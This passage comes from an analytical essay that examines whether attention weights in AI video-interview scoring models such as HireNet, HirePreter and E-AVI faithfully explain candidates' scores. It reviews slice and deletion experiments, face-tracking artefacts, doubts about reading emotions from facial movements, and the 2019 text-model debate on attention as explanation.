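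Lasso, a linear model that ignores most of its inputs, reached an F1 of 0.884, averaged over the two classes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.852, and random guessing scored 0.450. Hemamou and colleagues concluded that the events in a moment mainly determine its importance. This is reasonable for the tallest peaks in first answers, if "importance" means the attention weight. The experiment did not measure whether those events changed the score.

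The study also did not control for where in an answer each slice came from. Peaks cluster at the edges of an answer, and candidates mostly talk in the middle, so a classifier could do well by recognising someone who has not yet begun to speak. Comparison slices from the same point in other candidates' answers would have tested whether position explained the result.

Blinking, lip stretching, jaw dropping and lip tightening were the four action units that ranked highest in both classifiers. During the peaks, candidates kept their eyes closed for longer than usual, stretched or tightened their lips, and tended not to drop their jaws. Raised outer brows and movement towards or away from the camera also helped to identify a peak.

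In the Lasso model, a slice with more smiling than the rest of the answer was less likely to be an attention peak, with the other measurements equal. The action unit that pulls up the corners of the lips ranked sixth and had a negative coefficient. The smile in the HireNet illustration therefore seems to have been an exception, at least among first answers.

Hemamou and colleagues took the still jaw in this list as a sign of pauses and the lips as a sign of anxiety. But the list also fits a candidate operating the computer, with the mouth closed, the eyes lowered and the head moving towards the screen. A face tracker can mistake lowered eyelids for closed eyes. The random forest also used the vertical angle of the gaze and the up-and-down rotation of the head, which would help identify someone looking down.

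### Peaks and tracking failures

One measurement described the quality of the face tracking rather than the candidate. For every frame, OpenFace outputs a confidence value for whether it has located the face correctly. This value ranked eighth of all measurements in the random forest, ahead of every measurement of head position, and a fall in confidence ranked nineteenth. The classifiers used the same measurements as HireNet, so the network probably received the confidence value too. Hemamou and colleagues called the finding interesting but did not pursue it.

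OpenFace's tracking confidence may fall when a hand covers the mouth, the head turns away, the face leaves the picture or the light changes. Its estimates of facial muscle movements are then less reliable, so some peaks that look like lip stretching could be moments when the software had partly lost track of the face.

Even with good tracking, the estimates are imperfect. *Detecting Cognitive Appraisals from Facial Expressions for Interest Recognition* (2016) cautions that OpenFace did not detect all action units with high accuracy, and that its results are not comparable with psychological studies in which people code faces by hand. HireNet used a later version of OpenFace, but the caution about comparability still matters because the link between lip movements and interview anxiety comes from psychology.

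The random forest ranking gives no direction for a feature's association with attention peaks, so it doesn't show whether tracking confidence was usually low during them. Low confidence also wouldn't always mean an error, since it could result from a candidate covering their mouth, which a recruiter might notice. The share of peaks that mark tracking failures is therefore unknown. To investigate, a researcher could compare average confidence inside and outside the peaks, watch a sample of the low-confidence peaks, and repeat the analysis without them.

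### Predicting the verdict from one moment

In their third experiment, Hemamou and colleagues tested whether attention peaks contain more information about the recruiter's verdict than other moments do. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict the hirability label from a single slice of the first answer. One version of each classifier used the tallest peak and the other used a comparison slice.

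They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and is unrelated to attention. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hirable candidate higher than a randomly chosen unhirable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | AUC from a comparison slice | AUC from the tallest peak | Difference |
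|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.033 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.025 |
| Random forest | 0.545 | 0.554 | 0.009 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 0.528 | 0.537 | 0.009 |

Peaks did better than comparison slices with every classifier, but the AUCs were low. Given one candidate of each kind, Lasso would rank them correctly about 55% of the time from the peak and 52% from a comparison slice. Most of the peaks' advantage disappeared with the two non-linear classifiers, which can find more complicated patterns.

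Hemamou and colleagues gave intervals of ±0.003 to ±0.005 and reported all four differences as statistically significant. They trained each classifier 100 times on random resamples of the training data and compared the results. The intervals therefore show how much the AUC depends on the training sample, but not how much it depends on which candidates were in the test set.

That second source of error is much larger. With about 403 test answers, 45% of them from hirable candidates, a standard formula puts the standard error of the Lasso's 0.55 AUC at about 0.03. Its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.49 to 0.61, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance. Training the classifiers another thousand times would narrow the published intervals further but would not reduce this error, because the test set would be the same.

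A comparison of the two versions could be more precise than this suggests, because both were tested on the same people. An unusually easy set of candidates would raise both AUCs, and the difference between them would change less. But the Lasso difference of 0.033 would reach the usual threshold of significance only if the errors in the two AUCs had a correlation of more than 0.8. That seems high for weak predictions from different moments, but checking it would require the predictions for individual candidates. The agreement between the four classifiers adds little evidence, since they share the same test set.

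The experiment gives modest support to the least demanding use of attention curves, finding moments to rewatch. The support would be stronger if people had watched the slices. Peaks might be more useful to a recruiter, who sees a whole face and hears the words, than they are to Lasso, or they might not be useful to a recruiter at all.

The experiment doesn't help establish whether a score can be trusted, because it predicted the recruiters' verdicts rather than HireNet's output. Hemamou and colleagues were careful about the word "important", noting that a slice's value depends on the classifier that receives it. They planned a user study and a way to separate moments that help a candidate from moments that hurt.

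### The multimodal model

Multimodal HireNet, a later version by some of the same researchers, published in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* in April 2023, extended the analysis to voice and words. According to the abstract, attention shows which questions, moments and kinds of input contribute most to the output, and an overall analysis of the social signals in those moments allows an in-depth interpretation. Hemamou and colleagues also reported clearly better predictions than earlier models.

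Chloé Clavel, a co-author of all three papers, summarised the findings in two talks. In *How to integrate the socio-emotional component in conversational systems?*, Clavel (2022) described building a model that reproduces recruiters' assessments, finding its attention peaks, and then analysing their timing and content. The peaks again tended to occur at the beginning and end of an answer, and they contained breathing, filler words and certain action units. In *Socio-Conversational AI*, Clavel (2023) added that they also contained vocabulary linked to competencies.

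The 2023 talk also stated that the method assumes the model mimics the recruiters' decision. For the video model in *Slices of Attention*, this was only loosely true. Its F1 scores for the two classes, 0.607 and 0.628, imply that it agreed with the recruiters on about 62% of candidates, compared with about 55% for calling everyone "not hirable". A more accurate model makes the assumption safer, but it could still reach the same decisions as recruiters for different reasons. For example, if candidates with better lighting also tend to be better prepared, a model could rely on the lighting while a recruiter relies on the answer.

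As a final step, Clavel proposed checking the findings against research on human resources. Agreement would make the peaks more plausible but not more faithful, and it could hide an error if researchers had already used the same literature to interpret the peaks. Clavel called the method's results "very local" and said they do not allow anyone to retrace the whole decision.

The psychological labels for the action units also changed, from anxiety in 2019 to confusion and emphasis in the 2023 talk. The new model may have weighted different muscles. Still, a candidate would care a good deal about the difference between looking anxious and being emphatic, and attention weights can't distinguish the two.

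### From a facial movement to a state of mind

*Slices of Attention* bases its anxiety interpretation on a 2016 study of job interview anxiety by Amanda Feiler and Deborah Powell. Even if anxious candidates stretch their lips more often, a candidate who stretches their lips may not be anxious. Suppose a candidate is anxious for a quarter of an interview, and OpenFace detects lip stretching in 60% of the anxious moments and 30% of the calm ones. The candidate is then anxious in only 40% of the moments when OpenFace detects lip stretching.

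*Causal Inference in Nonverbal Dyadic Communication with Relevant Interval Selection* (2018), which also used OpenFace, warns that the action units of the lower face are less suitable for analysing emotion because speech often activates them. These units include lip stretching, lip tightening and jaw dropping, and candidates in a recorded interview spend most of their time talking.

Research on facial expressions gives further reason for caution. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on whether particular expressions reliably indicate six emotions, the Association for Psychological Science reported. They questioned whether the evidence was strong enough for the ways technology companies and others were using it, according to the association's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They said in Technology Networks' *Facial expression analysis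 tells us little about emotion* that software that tracks job applicants' faces might detect movements, but not what those movements mean psychologically.

Anxiety is not one of the six emotions in that review, so the review does not directly refute the interpretation of lip movements as signs of anxiety. But those six emotions have the best-known expressions, and if people's faces do not reliably show even anger, lip movements are unlikely to be a reliable sign of anxiety.

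*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reports similar results from photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. The scenarios covered 13 categories of emotion, and the actors used varied faces for the same emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario.

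In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes how a close-up of a woman's face takes on a different emotional meaning once the viewer learns that it shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. HireNet's video model has even less context than the close-up provides. It receives the question and the job title, but not the candidate's words. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) add in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people express emotion with the whole body, and much of the body is outside a webcam's view.

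Some researchers with large data sets are more optimistic, and their results show that faces carry information about emotion. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. They used the faces to predict the emotions that people in the same country reported on average for each video. When they combined the faces of many viewers, the correlation between predicted and reported emotion was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after a correction for sampling error.

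With a recording of a single viewer, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. Part of this drop occurs because people react differently to the same video, so the figures don't directly measure how well a person's face reveals their feelings. But an interview display relies on one person's face at one moment, without thousands of others to average over. The participants were also told to use their faces expressively, which should have made the task easier. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-recognition technology.

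*OpenAHBU* (November 2026), a paper on a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, reviews studies that connect action units with emotion, pain and depression. In one study, patients with major depression smiled less intensely on average than healthy people. This difference between groups would not justify diagnosing someone from one unsmiling face. The review also shows that a single movement can have many meanings. Brow lowering, which helped to identify HireNet's peaks, forms part of an index of pain and also occurs in actors' portrayals of sadness, anger and fear. In those portrayals, the brow movement peaked at different times for different emotions. The classifiers in *Slices of Attention* used averages over each slice, which lose most of that timing.

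*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, a May 2026 paper, claims in its full title that AI does this from facial expressions and head movements "much more correctly" than human interviewers. Even if a classifier could do this from a whole interview, that would not validate reading one smile as ingratiation, because the classifier's accuracy would come from many movements together.

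A safer display would name the movement and leave out the emotion. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022), which studies very brief expressions, offers some support for this. A classifier predicting which of eight emotions people reported feeling from their action units reached an F1 score of only 32.3 out of 100. The paper recommends action units as more consistent and reliable labels than emotions. The caption at second 12 would read "lips pressed together, tracking confidence low" instead of "anxious". A recruiter could check that against the recording, a candidate could dispute it, and the employer would be less likely to violate legal limits on emotion recognition.

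## Tests that remove attention or the moments it highlights

HireNet's attention peaks coincide with recognisable behaviour. In the slice experiments by Hemamou and colleagues, the moments at these peaks also predicted recruiters' verdicts slightly better than other moments did. Neither result involves the model's own score. To learn whether the weights affect that score, a researcher has to change the weights or the input and see how the score changes.

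Very few researchers have tested interview models by removing attention or the moments it highlights. The 2019 HireNet paper retrained its network with equal attention weights. The 2021 HirePreter paper gave its model the most heavily weighted segments first and then added the rest. In September 2026, the E-AVI paper deleted heavily weighted evidence and compared the damage with that from random deletions. Only the E-AVI experiment is a full deletion test, and E-AVI works quite differently from HireNet.

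### HireNet with equal weights

Hemamou and colleagues trained two reduced versions of HireNet alongside the full one. One takes a plain average of the hidden states, so every moment has the same weight. The other keeps attention but leaves out the question and the job title, so the weights depend only on the candidate's behaviour. The table gives the F1 score for the hirable class.

| Input | Plain average | Attention without context | Full HireNet |
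|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.617 | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| Voice | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| Video | 0.528 | 0.522 | 0.605 |

Without context, attention was slightly better than plain averaging on words and voice, and slightly worse on video. All three gaps are small for test sets of 702 to 794 candidates, where the standard error of an accuracy figure is nearly two percentage points. Hemamou and colleagues reported no error bars. They had hypothesised that some parts of an answer influence recruiters more than others, and they cited this comparison as support only for words and voice. Yet *Slices of Attention*, their detailed study of attention peaks, analysed only video.

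Attention did not make predictions from video more accurate. A model that weights every moment equally, and so has no peaks to display, did just as well. The common argument that attention must have found the moments that matter because it improves accuracy therefore fails for video. One likely reason for the equal performance is that the recurrent network has already passed information between moments before the pooling step, so a plain average can retain much of what the model needs. If many sets of weights work about equally well, little in training favors the set that marks the important moments. The position of a peak may then depend on accidents such as the random numbers that training starts from.

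The peaks may still affect the scores, because the averaging version was trained from scratch and its hidden states adapted to equal weights. Making the weights equal in an already trained attention model could change individual scores a great deal, as in the earlier worked example, where equal weights turned a rejection into a pass. Hemamou and colleagues did not run this test, although it is well known from research on text models.

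The full model's gain on video, from 0.522 to 0.605, is the largest in the table. Attention may contribute to it, because the question and job title help to set the weights. But HireNet also joins the question's vector directly to each answer's vector before the second recurrent network, so the wording of the question can affect the score without changing any weight. Hemamou and colleagues did not report a model with plain averages that still receives the question. If such a model scored about 0.60, context alone would account for the gain.

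Context could also help without any link to the candidate's behaviour. Questions and job titles, like the company names in a transcript, help to identify the vacancy and so to predict the verdict. Facial measurements contain much less information than a transcript about which job someone applied for, which would explain why context added 0.083 on video but only 0.018 on words. This explanation fits the voice model less well, since context should have helped it about as much as the video model but added only 0.028.

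### How much there is to explain

An F1 of 0.605 sounds better than it is. Suppose a program labels every candidate hirable without looking at the recordings. It finds all the hirable candidates, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the share $p$ of candidates who are hirable. F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

At the reported share of about 45%, that is 0.62. The full video model scores below this, and the word and voice models score only about 0.02 above it.

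F1 for the hirable class favors models that label many candidates hirable, so accuracy is a fairer measure here. It can be calculated from the published precision and recall if the test sets have the same share of hirable candidates as the whole dataset. On that assumption, the full video model agreed with recruiters on about 61% of candidates, compared with 55% for the version with plain averages and 54% for the version with attention but no context. Rejecting every candidate would give 55%, so the full model did learn something, but neither of the other versions improved on that baseline.

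The same arithmetic gives an accuracy of 60% for the word model, 63% for the voice model and about 61% for the baseline that predicts the majority verdict for each vacancy. The word model clearly beats that baseline on F1 (0.643 against 0.571), but largely because it labels about two-thirds of candidates hirable, so its higher F1 is weaker evidence than it seems that it learned about individual candidates. The published figures can't rule out that the word or video model only recognises vacancies. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, since a model and the baseline could be right about different people.

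Even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a score can be of little use to a recruiter, because the model's verdict is wrong for about four candidates in ten. If the vacancy drives a low score, the correct explanation is that the candidate applied for a job where recruiters like few people. An attention curve cannot show this because it covers only the moments of one answer. Softmax still makes the weights of those moments add up to 1, and some of them may form a peak.

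### Averaging in newer interview models

An interview model from December 2025 gives attention better support. In *RecruitView*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2025) published 2,011 video answers by students at the Manipal universities, averaging about 30 seconds each. Clinical psychologists made about 27,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question, judging, for example, which person seemed more confident. A statistical model turned these comparisons into scores on 12 scales, including personality traits, speaking skills and overall performance.

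The researchers' own scoring model mixes words, sound and images in a transformer and combines the results by attention pooling. They measured its performance by rank correlation, which is 1 when predicted and actual rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The full model reached 0.568, compared with 0.537 when plain averaging replaced attention pooling. A similar replacement in the final prediction stage lowered the correlation to 0.488.

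These drops are larger than HireNet's, but they come from one test set of 317 clips and are reported without error bars. A single correlation of this size would have a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between two models tested on the same clips can usually be estimated more precisely, but the drop to 0.537 remains uncertain. The drop to 0.488 is harder to interpret because the detailed description of the prediction stage includes no attention pooling that an average could replace.

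Even if both drops are real, the weights apply to items in which the transformer has already mixed information from words, sound and images, so they would not correspond exactly to moments of video. Gupta and colleagues did not report a deletion test. They prohibit using the dataset or model for employment decisions.

The competition-winning system by Li and colleagues does not use attention over time, and it performed about equally well with two simpler kinds of pooling. Averaging the video frames and sound gave a mean squared error of 0.1847 on the test set, and keeping only the largest values gave 0.1824.

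*EMMR*, the personality scorer based on multimodal language models, was tested with whole kinds of input removed. On one of the two datasets used, the mean squared error rose from 0.171 to 0.246 without video and to 0.478 without the transcript. Removing a whole input can't identify the important moments, but it is an easy first check. If removing all the video barely changed a model's scores, there would be little reason to study the peaks in its attention to the video.

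### Adding the most heavily weighted segments first

*HirePreter* (Rahman, Mahbub and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 260 online workers in the United States answering questions such as how they had handled an unfair division of work. Five experts rated whether they would hire the person in each video, and scores above the median counted as "hire". The researchers discarded 144 videos that were too poor to transcribe, which left 1,747, and used 174 of those as the test set.

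They trained separate models for words, voice and face. Combining the three gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the voice model and 62.1% for the face model. With 174 test videos, the 95% interval for the combined model runs from about 69% to 82%. It should be wider, because people in the dataset contributed nearly seven videos each on average, so the test set probably contains only about 26 people.

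Only the voice and face models use attention pooling over segments of the recording. To check the weights, Rahman and colleagues ranked the segments of each test answer by attention weight. They then gave the voice model the highest-weighted segments and gradually added the rest. Accuracy rose and then levelled off. They called this an "approximate validation" and concluded that the most important segments have the most influence on the model's decision.

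They did not report what happens when segments are added in random order. Accuracy would usually rise then too, because the model has more of the answer to work with. It could also level off, because candidates tend to sound much the same throughout an answer, and a few segments from anywhere may be nearly enough. Suppose the voice model reached 66% accuracy with the top 30% of segments. The weights would have picked out the informative parts if a random 30% gave only 58%, but not if it also gave 66%. The published result is compatible with either outcome.

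The experiment also measured agreement with the experts, but a faithful explanation has to account for the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy can stay the same even when that output changes a lot. For example, if removing some segments turned 20 correct decisions into errors and 20 errors into correct decisions, 40 of the 174 candidates would receive a different decision, but accuracy would be unchanged. A better test compares the model's score for part of an answer with its score for the full answer.

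Such a test also needs no human labels, which can be unreliable. For *AVI-Personality* (2026), a dataset of simulated applications for a management traineeship, at least two of five professional recruiters rated each participant. Their agreement on overall interview performance was only 0.379, where 1 is perfect, or 0.575 after allowing for some recruiters being stricter than others. Labels like these add noise to any test that relies on accuracy.

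Researchers in other fields have compared removal by attention with random removal. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) removed image regions from a model's input in order of attention, in reverse order and at random. The model's confidence fell fastest when the most attended regions were removed first. When the least attended were removed first, it hardly changed until most regions were gone. The area between the confidence curves for most-attended-first and random removal, which measures how much better the weights did than chance, was 0.145. Rahman and colleagues could have drawn a random curve for HirePreter without training a new model.

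Comparing the largest weights only with the smallest is too easy a test. *CVTA* (2026) tested a model that makes predictions from irregular time series by setting the three largest weights to zero, rescaling the others and measuring the change in error, then doing the same with the three smallest. Removing the largest weights increased the error substantially, and the paper took the results as evidence that the weights are faithful. But an item with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the weighted average, so removing it can hardly change the output. Removing the largest weights would probably increase the error more even if those weights had been assigned to arbitrary items.

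A random comparison is harder to pass, but it favours large weights for the same reason. Passing it shows that the highlighted items have more effect than most others, but not that they are ranked correctly or whether each one raised or lowered the score. The *CVTA* experiment compared the same predictions before and after removal and gave a confidence interval for the difference, an approach interview researchers could copy.

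### Where HirePreter's weights fall

Rahman and colleagues also averaged the attention weights at each position in the answer across all test videos. The face model gave more weight to the beginning and end. The voice model's weights fell sharply over the last 20 segments. The researchers attributed this drop to candidates who stop talking a few seconds before the two-minute limit.

If they are right, the face model gives large weights to seconds when many candidates have already finished answering. The doubts about HireNet's peaks at the edges of a recording therefore apply here too.

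Beside the attention curve for a voice or face, HirePreter displays the results of GradientSHAP, which estimates how much each acoustic or facial measurement affected the prediction. For words, it uses integrated gradients. This method starts from a neutral reference input, moves in small steps towards the actual input and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word along the way. The results have a sign, so the display can colour words green if they raised the predicted chance of being hired and red if they lowered it.

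Unlike an attention curve, the gradient methods show the direction of an effect and the measurement behind it. The word attributions were also higher at the beginning and end of answers. These attributions don't come from attention pooling, so they suggest that openings and endings affect the word model's predictions too. This is unsurprising for a transcript, since people often introduce their example at the start and state the outcome at the end.

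Rahman and colleagues checked the attributions the same way they checked the attention weights, by adding the most important measurements or words first. This check also lacks a random order for comparison. They did not report whether the gradient methods found the largest effects in the segments with the largest attention weights.

### Deleting written observations

E-AVI is the newest attention-based interview scorer with a published deletion test. Wang and colleagues trained it on the RecruitView recordings. The system produces written observations, each with a time span, a type and a sentence about what happened. The scorer converts each observation into a vector and includes three more vectors, called "source embeddings", which summarise the whole video, the soundtrack and the transcript in a form recruiters can't interpret. For each rating, such as speaking skills, an attention layer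 distributes its weights across both the observations and the source embeddings.

In the deletion test, Wang and colleagues removed the observations with the largest weights and left the source embeddings in place. This reduced performance more than removing the same number at random, especially on measures of correlation, and the gap grew as they removed more. The random comparison makes this better evidence than anything published for HireNet or HirePreter. Wang and colleagues called the effect moderate and described the test as one of sensitivity, "not complete causal attribution". Like Rahman and colleagues, they measured agreement with human ratings rather than the change in each candidate's score.

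They also removed whole parts of the system:

| Version of E-AVI | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.541 | 0.607 or 0.613 |
| Without observations | 0.435 | 0.612 |
| Without source embeddings | 0.261 | 0.670 |
| Without training on attention rules | 0.515 | 0.601 |

The observations clearly help with ranking. Without them, the correlation is about the same as the 0.440 reached by MiniCPM-o, a multimodal model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for comparison. But removing the source embeddings hurts performance far more, which means that much of what produces a candidate's score never appears in the list of observations.

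Wang and colleagues give two figures for the full system's error, 0.607 in the main results and 0.613 in the table of removals. The correlations are identical in both places, so one of the error figures is probably a misprint. Removing the observations slightly raises the error if 0.607 is correct, and very slightly lowers it if 0.613 is correct. Either way, the observations affect how E-AVI ranks candidates much more than how close its scores come to the human ratings.

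The displayed weights do not reveal how much of the work the source embeddings do. Before showing the weights, E-AVI rescales those of the observations so that they sum to 1:

$$\bar{\alpha}_{d,i} = \frac{\alpha_{d,i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{d,j}}$$

Here $\alpha_{d,i}$ is the original weight of observation $i$ for rating $d$, and the sum covers the $N$ observations but not the source embeddings. Suppose the source embeddings get 90% of the attention and one observation gets 4%. The display gives that observation a weight of 0.40, because it has 40% of the attention that went to observations. It would show the same weight if the source embeddings got no attention and the observation got 40% of the total. Wang and colleagues do not report how attention is usually split between source embeddings and observations. A display could add a line showing the source embeddings' share.

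E-AVI also answers follow-up questions about a candidate. If its existing observations are insufficient, the system searches the recording again and may add new ones, but it does not recalculate the score. An answer to "Why did she get a low score for confidence?" could therefore cite a pause that the scorer never received as an observation. The pause may be real, but a recruiter would need to know that the system added the observation after scoring.

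### Whether the observations are true

Two people checked 870 of E-AVI's observations, from 50 randomly chosen videos, against the recordings. They judged 80.8% fully supported, 12.1% partly supported or overstated, and 7.1% unsupported. Observations about words were most often fully supported (89.5%), followed by those about video (77.4%) and sound (74.8%). At about 17 observations per video, a candidate would get on average about one that is unsupported and two that are partly supported or overstated.

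These errors affect the scores. Wang and colleagues examined the 30 cases in which E-AVI did worst relative to MiniCPM-o. They attributed 17 mainly to errors in the observations and 8 to missing observations, leaving 5 in which the scoring step was the main problem.

The audit measured whether the observations are true of the recording, not whether they influenced the score. The same limit applies to systems that quote a candidate's words. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested language-model scoring with software that checks whether each supporting quotation occurs in the answer. This check catches invented quotations but, as Alsayed points out, it can't establish that a genuine quotation justifies the judgement attached to it.

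### Weights trained to match expectations

HireNet's developers never specified which moments deserved attention, but E-AVI's developers partly did. They wrote rules that link types of observation to ratings, for example speech pace to speaking skills and the structure of the content to answer quality. During training, the system minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{scoring error} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; m - (\bar{\alpha}_{d,i} - \bar{\alpha}_{d,j})\big)$$

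The first term penalises inaccurate scores. The second averages a penalty over every pair of observations in which the rules rank $i$ as more relevant than $j$ for rating $d$. The penalty is zero when the weight of $i$ exceeds that of $j$ by at least the margin $m$. Pairs that differ more in relevance under the rules count for more in the average. $\lambda$, set to 0.06, controls how much the rules matter relative to accuracy.

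Wang and colleagues set the margin at 0.05. With 17 observations, the average displayed weight is about 0.06, so the rules are designed to produce a gap nearly that large.

E-AVI was trained to highlight speech pace as the basis for a speaking score. A recruiter will probably find that highlight sensible, but its agreement with common sense is not evidence that the system discovered that pace matters, or that pace determined a given candidate's score. In HireNet, by contrast, an attention peak at a sensible moment would at least not have been built in.

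Training the weights this way could still make them more faithful. They are part of the calculation, so raising the weight on pace gives those observations more influence, and the model may learn to depend on them. But an observation's contribution is its weight times its value, so the model could instead give pace a large weight and a value that hardly varies between candidates. It would then get the useful information from the source embeddings, whose attention the rules don't constrain. The display would look the same in both cases.

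Removing the rules lowered the rank correlation from 0.541 to 0.515 but slightly reduced the error. The rules therefore affect the scores but seem to do little harm to accuracy overall. Running the deletion test with and without them would show how they affect faithfulness. If the gap between top and random deletions were smaller with the rules, the rules would have made the weights more plausible but less faithful.

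### From these tests to an attention curve

The three experiments support different conclusions because they intervene at different points. Training HireNet with equal weights shows that this kind of model doesn't need attention to be accurate on video without context, but it can't show whether a particular peak affected a particular score. HirePreter's experiment tests the displayed weights more directly because it used an already trained model. It shows that the most heavily weighted segments carry some information about the experts' ratings, but not that they carry more than other segments. E-AVI's deletion test shows that observations with larger weights are more influential on average.

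That result does not apply to a curve of facial movements. E-AVI encodes each observation separately, so deleting one removes it completely from the readable part of the input, whereas in HireNet the neighbouring hidden states would still contain information about a deleted smile. E-AVI's weights also benefit from hand-written rules, which HireNet's lack.

A deletion test of HireNet would use the trained model to compare the effect of deleting moments where attention peaks with the effect of deleting other stretches. Because peaks cluster near the beginning and end of answers, the other stretches should come from similar positions. The researchers would record how far each deletion moved the candidate's score and in which direction. Making all the attention weights equal in the same model would show how much the attention curve as a whole affects the score.

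Cutting words from an answer leaves an unnatural jump, and Alsayed's study suggests a way to avoid it. A language model wrote 540 interview answers, some with good evidence of a skill, some with evidence of poor practice and some without the information needed to judge. An answer written without that information still reads naturally. Alsayed used the answers to study when a system should decline to decide, but researchers could also use pairs of such answers to test whether a highlighted sentence drove a score. However, invented answers may not resemble what candidates say.

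These tests need a trained model and its recordings, but no new human labels. Hemamou and colleagues said they would not release theirs because the videos are personal data. Academic researchers can access RecruitView if they sign a usage agreement, so they could train a HireNet-style model on it and run the deletion test.

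## Experiments on attention as explanation in text models

Researchers who study text have run many of the tests that HireNet lacks. Their dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began in 2019. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks with additive attention, the same basic design as HireNet, but the inputs were film reviews, news articles and medical notes instead of facial measurements. Most of the networks were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with one hidden state for each word.

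### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on seven text classification datasets and several question-answering and sentence-comparison datasets.

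Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

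For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

Agreement was much stronger in a simpler network whose hidden states each depend on a single word. The average τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDb and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 overall. The earlier algebra predicts this for simple models. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weaker in recurrent networks because their hidden states mix information from different words.

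Kendall's τ has a weakness here, because a long review contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but they found that gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, even though the same noise affects their rankings too.

To test the second expectation, they kept the trained network and its hidden states and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks.

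Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that would leave a model's prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many such cases in every dataset.

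Medical notes about patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those notes indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves, and moving attention weight away from those words changed the prediction a lot. Even so, Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They conceded that the network's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

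### How many weights it takes to change a decision

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, checking only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the output layer. Their networks classified questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

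Removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But the effect was often small. In recurrent networks that assign weights to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed only about 9–14% of decisions, even though the average document had between 4 and 16 sentences.

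Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. In terms of the earlier algebra, the gradient roughly measures a hidden state's value, and the product roughly measures its contribution.

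Removing text in order of attention often changed the decision faster than removing it in random order, but gradient order did better. In each of the 16 networks whose hidden states mixed information from several words or sentences, the gradient order was faster than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. This is probably partly because attention weights don't show whether a sentence supports or opposes the decision. An attention ranking may start by removing a heavily weighted sentence that opposes the decision, which strengthens it.

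The amount of mixing also mattered. When recurrent networks assigned weights to hundreds of individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large share of them before the decision changed. Decisions changed sooner in networks whose hidden states covered only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still in networks with no mixing, where attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. These results, from a different test, support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

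### Four tests of a trained model

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as if they were independent of the rest of the model. An attention layer computes the weights, and training adjusts that layer together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. It is not surprising that they found alternative weights, since an average IMDb review gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one number, the model's prediction, to keep constant.

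They also argued that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, so a second set of weights that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first set false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on Jain and Wallace's datasets.

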